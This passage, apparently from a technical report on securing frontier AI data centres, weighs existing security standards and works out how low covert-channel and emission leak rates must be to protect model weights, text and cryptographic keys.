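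The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models for a single owner. It concluded that the standards work well in the environments they were written for, but that none was designed for AI training. It recommends starting from NIST's baseline for high-impact systems and adding requirements for AI. That baseline contains neither the control for covert channels nor the one for emissions, so anyone who follows this advice has to add both. The foundation lists emissions among the gaps, but its near-term recommendations concern other matters, such as protecting saved copies of a model during training.

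### Which data rate to aim for

For weights, a limit of about a kilobit per second per group is roughly right. Keeping a terabyte from leaving a site within a year requires a site-wide limit of 254 kbit/s, or about 1.5 kbit/s for each of 174 groups. If a thief can compress the weights to 131 GB, the limit falls to 33 kbit/s for the site and about 190 bit/s per group. At 5 kbit/s per group, the site could leak 870 kbit/s, enough to carry out a terabyte in 106 days or the compressed file in two weeks if the attacker had malware in every group and received every signal. Few attackers could manage this, so an operator might reasonably set a looser limit and spend the money saved on searching for receivers.

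Protecting text requires a much lower bandwidth limit. At 17 bits per token, a 5 kbit/s channel carries about 300 tokens per second and would transmit five pages of research findings in 24 seconds.

No realistic limit on the leak rate is low enough to protect keys. Keeping a 256-bit key secret for a year would require limiting the leak to one bit every 34 hours. Going from 1 kbit/s to that rate would take 81 dB of attenuation on top of the 62 dB calculated earlier, or 143 dB in total, while a good shielded room provides 100 dB. Slow changes in power and magnetic fields would also get past the shield. Keys therefore need hardware that never releases them to software, and the rooms around that hardware need stricter protection than the machine halls.

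Cankaya divides the site in a similar way. A leak of a few kilobits per second is tolerable around the monitored servers. But the system also includes a small evaluation environment, perhaps three racks, where the inspectors' own computers handle the owner's secrets. A leak of a few bits could matter there, and the environment is small enough to guard with extreme caution. A model developer could treat its key servers the same way. The control room also needs the stricter protection, because its video cables are the fastest radio transmitters on the site and a room with a few desks is far easier to shield than a hall full of racks.
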